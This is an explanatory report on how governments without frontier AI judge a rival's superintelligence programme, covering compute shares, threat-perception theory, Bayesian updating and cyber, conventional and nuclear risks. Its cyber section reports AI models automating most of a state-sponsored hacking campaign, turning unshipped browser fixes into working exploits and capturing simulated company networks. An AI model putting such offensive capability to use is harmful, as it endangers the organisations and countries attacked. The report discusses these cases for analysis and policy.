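# How states without frontier AI view a rival's superintelligence programme

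## Which states are outside the lead, and what threat perception means

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human ability in nearly every cognitive task, including research, engineering, persuasion and military planning. The companies closest to building it are in the United States and, some months behind, in China. Most countries have no such company. Their governments can buy access to foreign systems, try to build their own, or try to slow the leading countries. Their choice depends partly on how far along they believe those countries are, and partly on threat perception, which is a government's judgement of how much harm another actor could do to it and how likely that harm is.

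Much of the security literature discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, rather than artificial superintelligence (ASI). A state with AGI would have, in effect, a very large and cheap supply of capable workers, while a state with superintelligence might have weapons or scientific methods that outsiders did not understand well enough to counter. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay, Segal reports that many leaders of AI companies expect model performance to keep rising predictably with size, data and computing power. If it does, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. Segal adds that other researchers are more sceptical.

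A frontier programme is a company's or a state's effort to train models at or near the most capable level in the world. Strategists most fear that such a programme will produce a decisive strategic advantage, a term popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to dominate all other actors whatever they do. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 did not meet that standard, since the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe and built a bomb. A lead in AI would be decisive only if rivals could neither copy it nor offset it in time, which depends largely on whether AI can take over the work of improving AI. Segal thinks that if it can, and if development still requires enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital, the countries behind the two AI powers will never catch up.

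### Where the lead lies in December 2026

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, and a country's share of those chips is the plainest measure of its weight in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, with growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Using customs records and data on domestic production, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 (*Geopolitics of AI*) that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

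Other estimates of China's position are similar. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity, while Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine times. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11%, but it measures capacity in gigawatts of electric power, which favours countries whose chips use more electricity for the same work. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, with Germany, Japan and France marginal. Those data cover clusters and not all chips, so the difference between 15% and 10% is not evidence that China has lost ground.

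The location of computing power is also a poor guide to who controls it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government may therefore have a large data centre on its territory and still depend on a foreign firm, and on that firm's home government, for permission to use it. Advocates of sovereign AI want to solve this problem by putting models, computing power and data under a state's own legal and physical control.

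The gap between models is much narrower than the gap in chips. It matters to states outside the lead mainly because of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. The best open-weight model is roughly the best model any state can get without permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each leading open model by looking back to the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed by 93 days. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177.

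Ninety-three days is near the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open models between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking and cyber defence at six to seven months, which may matter more to a defence ministry than any average. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. Wang estimates that Chinese laboratories as a whole are six to nine months behind.

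Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. This is most likely because developers tune their models, knowingly or not, to tests they can see. The gap also depends on when it is measured. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that when the model came out in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above every American model but one. Six weeks later, a newer American model was well ahead of it on a different index from the same firm. All these comparisons leave out anything the companies have built but not released.

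Parrack argues that a trailing state should worry more about its gap in chips than about how many months behind it is. As AI does more of the research, a state with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel. Once the models are finished, it can also run more AI workers for the economy and, if needed, the armed forces. On this view, a three-month lag today is a poor guide to the lag in 2028. The argument depends on the lead in chips holding, and Parrack considers whether it could weaken if China pools its computing power when American companies cannot, or if US export controls fail.

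### Sorting the states outside the lead

A non-leading state has no frontier AI programme on its territory that could lead the field. China does not fit this definition well. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S*, a report for the Associated Press, name Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the companies narrowing the gap. But China is behind in chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's chief chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing power through 2025. China is therefore best treated as a trailing competitor. It is a useful comparison because it faces the same American lead as other states but can respond with its own programmes.

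The remaining states differ first in their relation to the leaders. Japan relies on its ally, the United States, for its defence, so it has reasons both to welcome American success and to fear dependence on it. Russia is an adversary of the United States and has to plan for American AI being used against it. Vietnam is unaligned. It belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes as taking a non-aligned approach to the tension between the United States and China. Vietnam has a modest industrial plan to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from one to eight percent in ten years.

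Two kinds of asset distinguish some of these states, whatever their alignment. One is a chokepoint, a step in the AI supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. The Netherlands holds one through ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips. Taiwan holds another through TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. A small state with a chokepoint can hurt a frontier programme in ways that a much larger state without one cannot. However, the Dutch government would have to defy its main ally to use ASML against the United States.

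The other asset is nuclear weapons. France has a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can still retaliate after an attack. No rival can easily coerce such a state by ordinary means, so it has a particular reason to ask whether a superintelligence could find its submarines or disable its command system. That question hardly arises for Vietnam. The groups overlap, since France is also an American ally and Russia is both a nuclear power and an adversary.

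Writers also use the looser term "middle power" for a non-leading state with enough wealth, technology or influence to affect others. Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among the middle AI powers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them alone can match American or Chinese capabilities, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

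### What makes a rival's strength look like a threat

If power alone frightened governments, every state outside the lead would fear the United States most, and by a wide margin. Stephen Walt took up a puzzle of the same shape in a 1985 article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, and then in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). The older theory of the balance of power held that states join together against the strongest. During the Cold War, however, most of the rich and capable states sided with the United States, which was stronger than the Soviet Union. Walt's answer was that states balance against threats, and that power is only one of four things that make a state threatening:

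- *Aggregate power*: its total resources, such as population, industry and technology.
- *Proximity*: how near it is, since states can project force more easily over short distances.
- *Offensive capability*: its ability to threaten another state's territory or sovereignty at an acceptable cost.
- *Perceived intentions*: how aggressive it seems to be.

The Soviet Union was weaker overall than the United States, but it was close to western Europe, heavily armed for attack and apparently hostile. Walt also found that states usually balance against a threat and seldom bandwagon, or side with its source. The exceptions tended to be weak states with no ally in reach.

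The four factors apply unevenly to AI. The American share of chips is a fair proxy for aggregate power. Proximity matters somewhat less, because distance makes little difference to a cyberattack, but it still matters for drones and missiles that AI makes more accurate. Offensive capability is hard to judge from outside. Threat perception therefore depends heavily on perceived intentions, which are unusually difficult for foreign governments to judge because they must assess the companies as well as the state. Segal points to the dispute of late 2025 and early 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its model in operations in Iran. The episode would not have reassured a foreign ministry trying to work out who would command an American superintelligence.

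Walt's theory gives its four factors no fixed weights, so an analyst can explain almost any alignment after the event by stressing whichever factor fits. This makes the theory more useful for identifying what to look for in a government's statements than for predicting what the government will do.

Fear can also grow when every state's intentions are peaceful. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Robert Jervis, 1978) explains how. The steps one state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe, so they respond in kind and everyone ends up worse off. Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. States can arm themselves without alarming their neighbours if defence is stronger and their preparations are recognisably defensive. But when attack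 is stronger and the two kinds of preparation look alike, even states that want only to be left alone have reason to arm early and suspect each other.

AI seems to sit near this dangerous end, at least in how hard it is to tell attack from defence. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Defenders and attackers both need the skill of understanding a flaw, so a government watching a rival train a model with that skill cannot tell which use the rival intends. It is less clear whether attack has the lasting advantage, since a defender with the same model can find and fix the flaws first.

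Leaders who know their own aims are defensive tend to make this worse by assuming that others know it too, so they read a frightened reaction as a hostile one. Jervis described this habit earlier, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

### Why an ally's lead can alarm

On Walt's account, an ally seems less threatening because its intentions are not seen as hostile, but this reassurance lasts only while those intentions stay the same and its partners remain useful to it. Glenn Snyder, in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), described two fears that every ally has: abandonment, when the partner fails to help, and entrapment, when the partner drags it into a quarrel it does not share. Superintelligence could increase both fears. A leading state that no longer needed foreign bases, intelligence or soldiers would have less reason to honour its promises,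 and one confident of winning might take risks close to its allies' borders. The leading state also cannot make a binding promise today about how it will use its future strength, which is known as the commitment problem.

Friendly states can also put pressure on each other without a superintelligence. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, although both countries are American allies. Liu notes that South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. In AI, the pressure could come from a company. Segal warns that the large technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or content rules. In June 2026, a US government order on access to AI models gave allies a new reason to think about their dependence. An accident with a powerful system could also harm a country even if it was on good terms with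 the developer.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A government that fears a rival's programme may consider a pre-emptive or a preventive attack, terms that newspapers often treat as synonyms. A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker thinks is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue over how close Egypt was to attacking. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival growing stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a nuclear weapon. Many international lawyers accept pre-emption in narrow circumstances, but far fewer accept prevention, because almost any state could use it to justify attacking a neighbour that was growing stronger.

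Sabotaging a data centre to delay a superintelligence would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, since no attack would be imminent. The distinction would be hard to apply in practice, because a government convinced that its rival was weeks from a decisive strategic advantage would probably believe, and would certainly say, that it was acting at the last possible moment.

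## How a government judges a programme it cannot see into

A government without frontier AI has to estimate what a rival's models can do now and how soon they might give the rival a decisive strategic advantage. It has only partial evidence, because developers keep their newest systems and most of their methods secret.

### What outsiders can and cannot observe

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
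|---|---|---|
| Model releases | The least that a developer can do | The developer may have stronger models in-house |
| Benchmark results | How models compare on the same tasks | Developers may have tuned their models to public tests |
| Published proofs | That a model solved an open problem, since anyone can check the argument | Skill in mathematics may not carry over to weapons or strategy, and outsiders cannot see how much people helped |
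| Data-centre construction | The scale of future training, from satellite images and power connections | The building does not reveal what its chips will do |
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much computing power a country has | Smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad escape the count |
| Company and official statements | Plans and priorities | Companies want investors, and officials want budgets or want to deter rivals |
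| Espionage | Unreleased models and internal schedules | Few states do it well, and sources may lie |

Large amounts of hardware are the hardest part of an AI programme to hide. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that rival projects are probably quite visible as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. For instance, if a new method let a developer train a leading model on a tenth of the chips, foreign analysts might not notice the site.

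Outsiders know much less about unreleased models, and less still about how far AI research has been automated. A decisive lead depends largely on that automation. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, much of the best information about it remains inside the companies, so progress could accelerate with little warning. Satellite images are little help, since a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are serving customers or running experiments.

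Intentions are also hidden. In August 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) was still asking whether, and how far, China is pursuing AGI rather than useful but less capable systems. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect outsiders to notice major breakthroughs, because companies lead the field and want publicity. But military purposes are hard to detect, because civilian and military AI can look identical and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose commercial and military secrets.

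Even a model that officials can use themselves is hard to judge, because its abilities are uneven. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Claude model that could sometimes do hours of a junior software engineer's work but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many commentators were disappointed and some declared progress had stalled, although the model's scores on several common benchmarks were on trend. The paper advises following long-term trends instead of reacting to single releases.

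Some governments are far better equipped than others to judge a rival's programme. Negele and colleagues estimate that Britain had at least 300 people working on AI policy and on tracking the technology in late 2025, and its AI Security Institute could test leading American models. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half the British institute's budget, and has no mandate for defence or national security. Germany had no equivalent body. Even in the United States, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has urged intelligence agencies to get better at collecting and analysing information on foreign AI.

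### Updating a belief

Suppose a government puts the chance that a rival is near a decisive lead at 5%. Its analysts then see a signal, such as a laboratory suddenly stopping publication of its research. They judge the probability of this signal to be 0.8 if the rival is near a decisive lead and 0.2 if it is not.

In 1,000 hypothetical situations like this one, the rival is near a decisive lead in 50. The signal appears in 40 of those 50 and in 190 of the other 950, so it is correct in 40 of the 230 cases where it appears, or about 17%. If a second signal of the same strength also appears, independent of the first, 32 of the 40 true cases and 38 of the 190 false ones remain. The probability that the rival is near a decisive lead rises to 32 out of 70, or about 46%.

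This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply with odds. Each signal multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or four, so they go from 1:19 to 4:19 and then to 16:19. After the same two signals, a government that began at 1% would be at 14%, while one that began at 20% would be at 80%. Two allies with different starting estimates could therefore share all their intelligence and still disagree about whether there was an emergency.

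The probability of a false alarm matters just as much. An executive raising money may well say that AGI is close whether or not it is. If the executive would say so with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.8 when it is false, the statement raises a 5% belief to only 5.6%. Silence can be uninformative too. If a rival near a decisive lead would show the signal with probability 0.8, its absence should reduce analysts' belief from 5% to 1.3%. If the rival hides its work well and the probability is only 0.3, the belief falls only to 4.4%.

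### Why repeated claims count for less

The jump to 46% depends on the two signals being independent, but statements from the leading laboratories are not independent. Their executives read the same research, hire from one another and compete for the same investors, and each has a reason to match a rival's bold forecast. Ministers, journalists and think tanks then repeat the executives' claims.

Suppose three executives make the same prediction. If a government treats each statement as an independent signal of the strength used above, its belief will rise from 5% to 77%. But if one executive's prediction makes the next almost certain, whether or not the claim is true, the second should add very little. If the second prediction has a probability of 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.9 when it is false, it would raise the belief from 17.4% after the first prediction to 18.2%.

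Intelligence agencies have mistaken a large number of reports from one source for strong evidence. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American agencies had around a hundred reports from an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile laboratories for biological weapons.

A milder case arose in Brussels in May 2025, when the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, told a budget conference that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, not around 2050 as officials had once assumed. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked for the evidence. The National (2025) reported that the group accused her of relying on Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In its reply, the Commission also cited the scientific literature and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the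 University of Montreal, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025).

The critics overstated how narrow the evidence was, but they were partly right. The three executives all gain if governments believe that powerful AI is near, and Nvidia sells chips to the other two companies. Bengio has no comparable commercial stake, but he draws on much of the same published research. Together, the four probably provide closer to two independent signals than four.

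More than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the remark. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports a spokesperson's reply that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year and was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. That is a much weaker claim than the one in the speech.

### Do beliefs matter more than reality?

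Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence and stability than the actual rate of progress. To launch a preventive attack, a leader must believe that the rival's success would be intolerable and that attacking is better than waiting, and either belief could be wrong.

Iraq supports Mueller's argument, since the United States and its allies went to war partly over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Western governments made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, which secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. They did not grasp its scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Until then, the danger influenced their policy much less than it would have if they had known.

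*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president. They first read that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and later that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who thought AGI would give the first state to build it an important advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. All the participants had the same scenario, so their disagreement came largely from what they already believed. However, the sessions were role-play about American policy, and a government with fewer weapons and more to fear from retaliation might be more cautious.

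Mueller's argument concerns the decision to attack and is a weaker guide to danger in general. If a rival's AI can break into military networks, a government is equally exposed whether or not it believes this, and probably less prepared if it does not. The rival's actual capability also affects beliefs in the long run, because a real lead tends to produce more signals than an imaginary one.

If Mueller is right, a leading state can make itself less safe by boasting. Mueller advises the US government not to oversell the military potential of AGI while rivals feel insecure, but admits that the government has little influence compared with companies that need investors. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also traces the danger to an expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.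 Foreign governments could come to believe this without any change in the technology.

### Would faster and more open progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist in the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is the period before AGI arrives, when states know that something transformative may be coming but cannot tell who is close or what a rival intends. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. Kreps therefore argues that faster progress could be safer, if key governments and companies can follow it through published evaluations, the scale of computing power and similar evidence. AGI might later help prevent crises by forecasting how an adversary would interpret a move.

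Openness and speed need separate tests. Openness would certainly correct false alarms: if the rival had no decisive lead, the government that had put the chance of one at 46% would learn that. But if the rival did have one, the government would become nearly certain of it. Suppose the government would attack only if it put the chance above 60%. At 46% it would hold back, but by its own estimate there is a 46% chance that full disclosure would push it past that threshold.

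The Cold War shows that better information about a rival can reassure the stronger side and give the weaker one a reason to take risks. Kreps attributes the crises of 1945 to 1962, including the one over Cuba, to deep uncertainty between the superpowers. In the late 1950s many Americans did wrongly believe that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, which reassured the American government. But in October 1961 American officials publicly described how far ahead they were, and many historians think that Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up for Soviet weakness.

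The case for speed is weaker. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that fast competition is itself the danger, because developers cut corners on safety and security to stay ahead. Brundage notes that external testing of new models now often lasts days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. More mature testing methods explain some of the change, but probably not all of it. Competition also gives developers a reason to be secretive, so speed may undermine the openness that Kreps's argument depends on. Kreps recognises part of this problem, noting that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress and its rival does not.

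Rapid progress also makes evidence go out of date. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at about seven months in software development and five months in cybersecurity. At that rate, if a ministry takes seven months to gather evidence and agree on an assessment, the software capabilities it describes will be about half those of current models.

Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, although systems resembling it may come sooner. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and there is less reason to take risks to shorten it.

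Simulations do not settle the dispute. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play states and technology companies and choose each turn's moves without knowing what the others will do. The facilitators concluded that AI races are destabilising. But the game combines racing with secrecy, so their conclusion is consistent with both Kreps's view and Brundage's. The facilitators also decide the outcome of each move, so the outcomes partly reflect their own beliefs. In a Paris session described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan.

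Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed. Even openness may do little for a country such as Vietnam or Brazil if the information reaches only the "key governments and peer companies" that Kreps has in mind.

### Dismissing superintelligence as fiction

A government can also make the opposite mistake of treating unreliable forecasts as evidence that superintelligence will not arrive. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that executives' forecasts reflect their financial interests, and that policymakers should stop talking about AGI and superintelligence. Those interests are a good reason to give the forecasts little weight. But if a government already puts the chance of superintelligence at 5%, a worthless forecast gives it no reason to change that estimate.

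Starting with an estimate of zero is dangerous because no evidence can change it, and starting with a tiny one is nearly as bad. A government that starts at 0.1% will reach only 1.6% after the two signals in the example, and it may have few options left by the time it takes the danger seriously. Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and that hype makes it especially hard for leaders to evaluate claims about AI. Carnegie used this to argue for concentrating on more certain problems, but it is at least as good an argument for keeping an estimate and revising it.

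Some common doubts have also become outdated. *Beyond the AI hype*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, collects questions from policymakers and others, including whether AI is really improving or just getting better at taking tests. That doubt was fair when most of the evidence came from benchmarks. It is much less persuasive now that AI regularly makes breakthroughs in mathematics, since a model cannot have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. Even so, *Should you believe the AI hype?*, written by three academics for the London School of Economics in February 2026, answers its own question with "Probably not".

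### What officials outside the United States and China believe

The evidence is thin. It is mostly speeches, parliamentary answers and exercises, and much of it comes from Britain and the EU. Public statements may also differ from private beliefs. Von der Leyen, for example, was speaking about a budget, and her remark helped make the case for flexible spending plans.

The British government has avoided committing itself to a date. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, wrote in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AGI was uncertain but that the government must take the possibility seriously. Two weeks later, in a House of Lords debate also published by Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities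 by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected in the next couple of years, which was sooner and more certain than what he had said. A few minutes later Lord Ranger told the House that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all".

Some officials elsewhere in Europe have gone further. Shrishak and Birhane quote Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, as saying that machines now surpass human intelligence. In its AI Continent Action Plan, which Negele and colleagues also cite, the European Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI. Neither statement implies that the United States or China is near a decisive lead, because a government can expect very capable AI and still assume that several countries will have it.

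For an American comparison, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents, many of them serving in the US government, expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership. The survey's partner was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so people already worried about the subject may have been more willing to answer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* draws on more than 350 foreign-policy experts around the world, but they answered a different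 question, about how concentrated AI capabilities would be in 2035.

The closest thing to an international exercise took place in Washington in May 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Council of Councils Fifteenth Annual Conference* (2026) describes how 33 people from institutes in 18 countries, mostly policy experts rather than serving officials, discussed AI and worked through an imagined crisis involving frontier systems. They generally agreed that AI was not a bubble and doubted that the rules used to limit nuclear weapons would work for AGI. Both groups in the crisis exercise worried about mass unemployment and about how to tell who or what had caused an attack or malfunction. One group also feared that a company might become as powerful as a state.

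## Fears of military defeat, coercion and accident

Karl Mueller of RAND has sorted the powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner. The list appears in the collection by Kreps and colleagues and has four entries:

- offensive military and cyber power that other states cannot defend against
- defences that make the owner safe from attack, especially from a large nuclear strike
- explosive economic growth that shifts the balance of power
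- tools for manipulating the politics of other countries.

Mueller reports these claims without endorsing them. Growth mostly raises economic fears, which the next section covers. The other three raise the fear that a leading state could defeat or coerce a weaker one before the weaker state could respond.

### Cyberattack

Governments have more evidence about cyber power than about anything else on the list. To coerce a country with cyberattacks, a leading state would have to get into many of its essential systems, such as electricity, payments and military communications, stay there undetected, and then disable them at the same time for long enough to matter. The victim's government would have to choose between giving in and letting daily life break down, possibly while its army could not move supplies.

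Cyberattacks have rarely had effects near this scale. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that this is because attackers cannot confidently predict an operation's effects, are hindered by secrecy rules and have too few experts. Cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many analysts had expected a sweeping cyber offensive. CNAS (2025) attributes this modest role to the months of planning and thousands of hours of labour that sophisticated attacks take. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts.

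That shortage was already easing in 2025. In November Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty targets worldwide. According to Threat Beat's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the group automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test single skills, so the institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in three of ten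 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It initially failed a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, but later completed it in three of ten attempts.

Nobody was defending these networks, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests therefore show that it can take over small, weakly protected networks, such as many hospitals and town councils probably have, but not how it would perform against a defence ministry. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that tests now need live defenders because the simpler ones have become too easy for AI agents.

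Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes two skills an attacker needs: finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (the 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

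The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities across 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found as many with the same money. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Epoch AI still thinks defenders would have to patch their software much faster if such models became widely available.

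A country's exposure therefore depends partly on whether its defenders get a new model before attackers do. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to firms that maintain critical software, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. Csernatoni and Pawlak record that Anthropic added 150 organisations in fifteen countries in June 2026. Every country benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but an American programme is unlikely to check software that only one country's tax office or grid operator uses. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about these models, and argues from earlier cyber crises that these countries are stronger working together.

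Those governments also have to prepare for attacks by both novices and highly capable states. Sperisen and colleagues find that AI agents make novices capable of offensive hacking. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expects the most advanced operations to remain with highly capable states, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs*. Both claims are probably right, since criminals can do a lot of damage with older methods than those a leading state uses.

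Defenders could blunt a large cyberattack by using an equally good model to find their flaws first, disconnecting the most important equipment, and repairing damage quickly. Corrupted data is harder to deal with because the victim may not notice it. In *Red Kraken*, a wargame by the Washington think tank CSIS, an AI agent playing China set out to disrupt the contractors that supply the American military. It then targeted the data that logistics software uses to forecast demand and route cargo. A small ally that relied on the same contractors would have suffered too.

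### Conventional defeat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents without neutralising their nuclear deterrents, for example with a new generation of drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those deterrents too. Subnuclear dominance would be enough to defeat a state without nuclear weapons.

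A leading state would need far more than a brilliant weapon design to reach even the lower level. Stanford political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that someone still has to build the factories, organise production and train the army to use the weapon. Each of these involves thousands of small decisions and many people with conflicting interests. Fearon expects AGI's most important military effects to come from making a country's defence industry more efficient, which would take time and be partly visible from outside.

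Fearon also guesses that AGI would favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance makes them easier to hit. But early users of a new technology can win territory, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. The worst case for a weaker state would be an opponent that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the other side's communications and sensors. Fearon thinks this could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while, but does not know whether this scenario is realistic.

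A leading state can also weaken another country's forces by withholding a service. During the war in Iran, the American satellite company Planet Labs announced that it would withhold images of the conflict zone indefinitely, at the White House's request. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* uses the case to show how much military AI depends on satellites, data and cloud systems that other countries control. Even an excellent targeting system could be useless to a middle power if a foreign supplier withheld the images it needs.

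### How AI could undo nuclear deterrence

France and other nuclear states rely on a secure second strike, so a rival that wanted to dominate them would have to destroy their weapons before they could use them, or intercept nearly everything they launched. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might help with both. Better sensors and analysis could reveal the position of submarines, making the ocean "transparent", or find every mobile missile launcher on land. A much better missile defence could stop any surviving missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that autonomous weapons might destroy command centres before anyone could order retaliation. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could enable a state to overcome a rival's second strike, and that a successful first strike could start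 and end a great-power war within hours.

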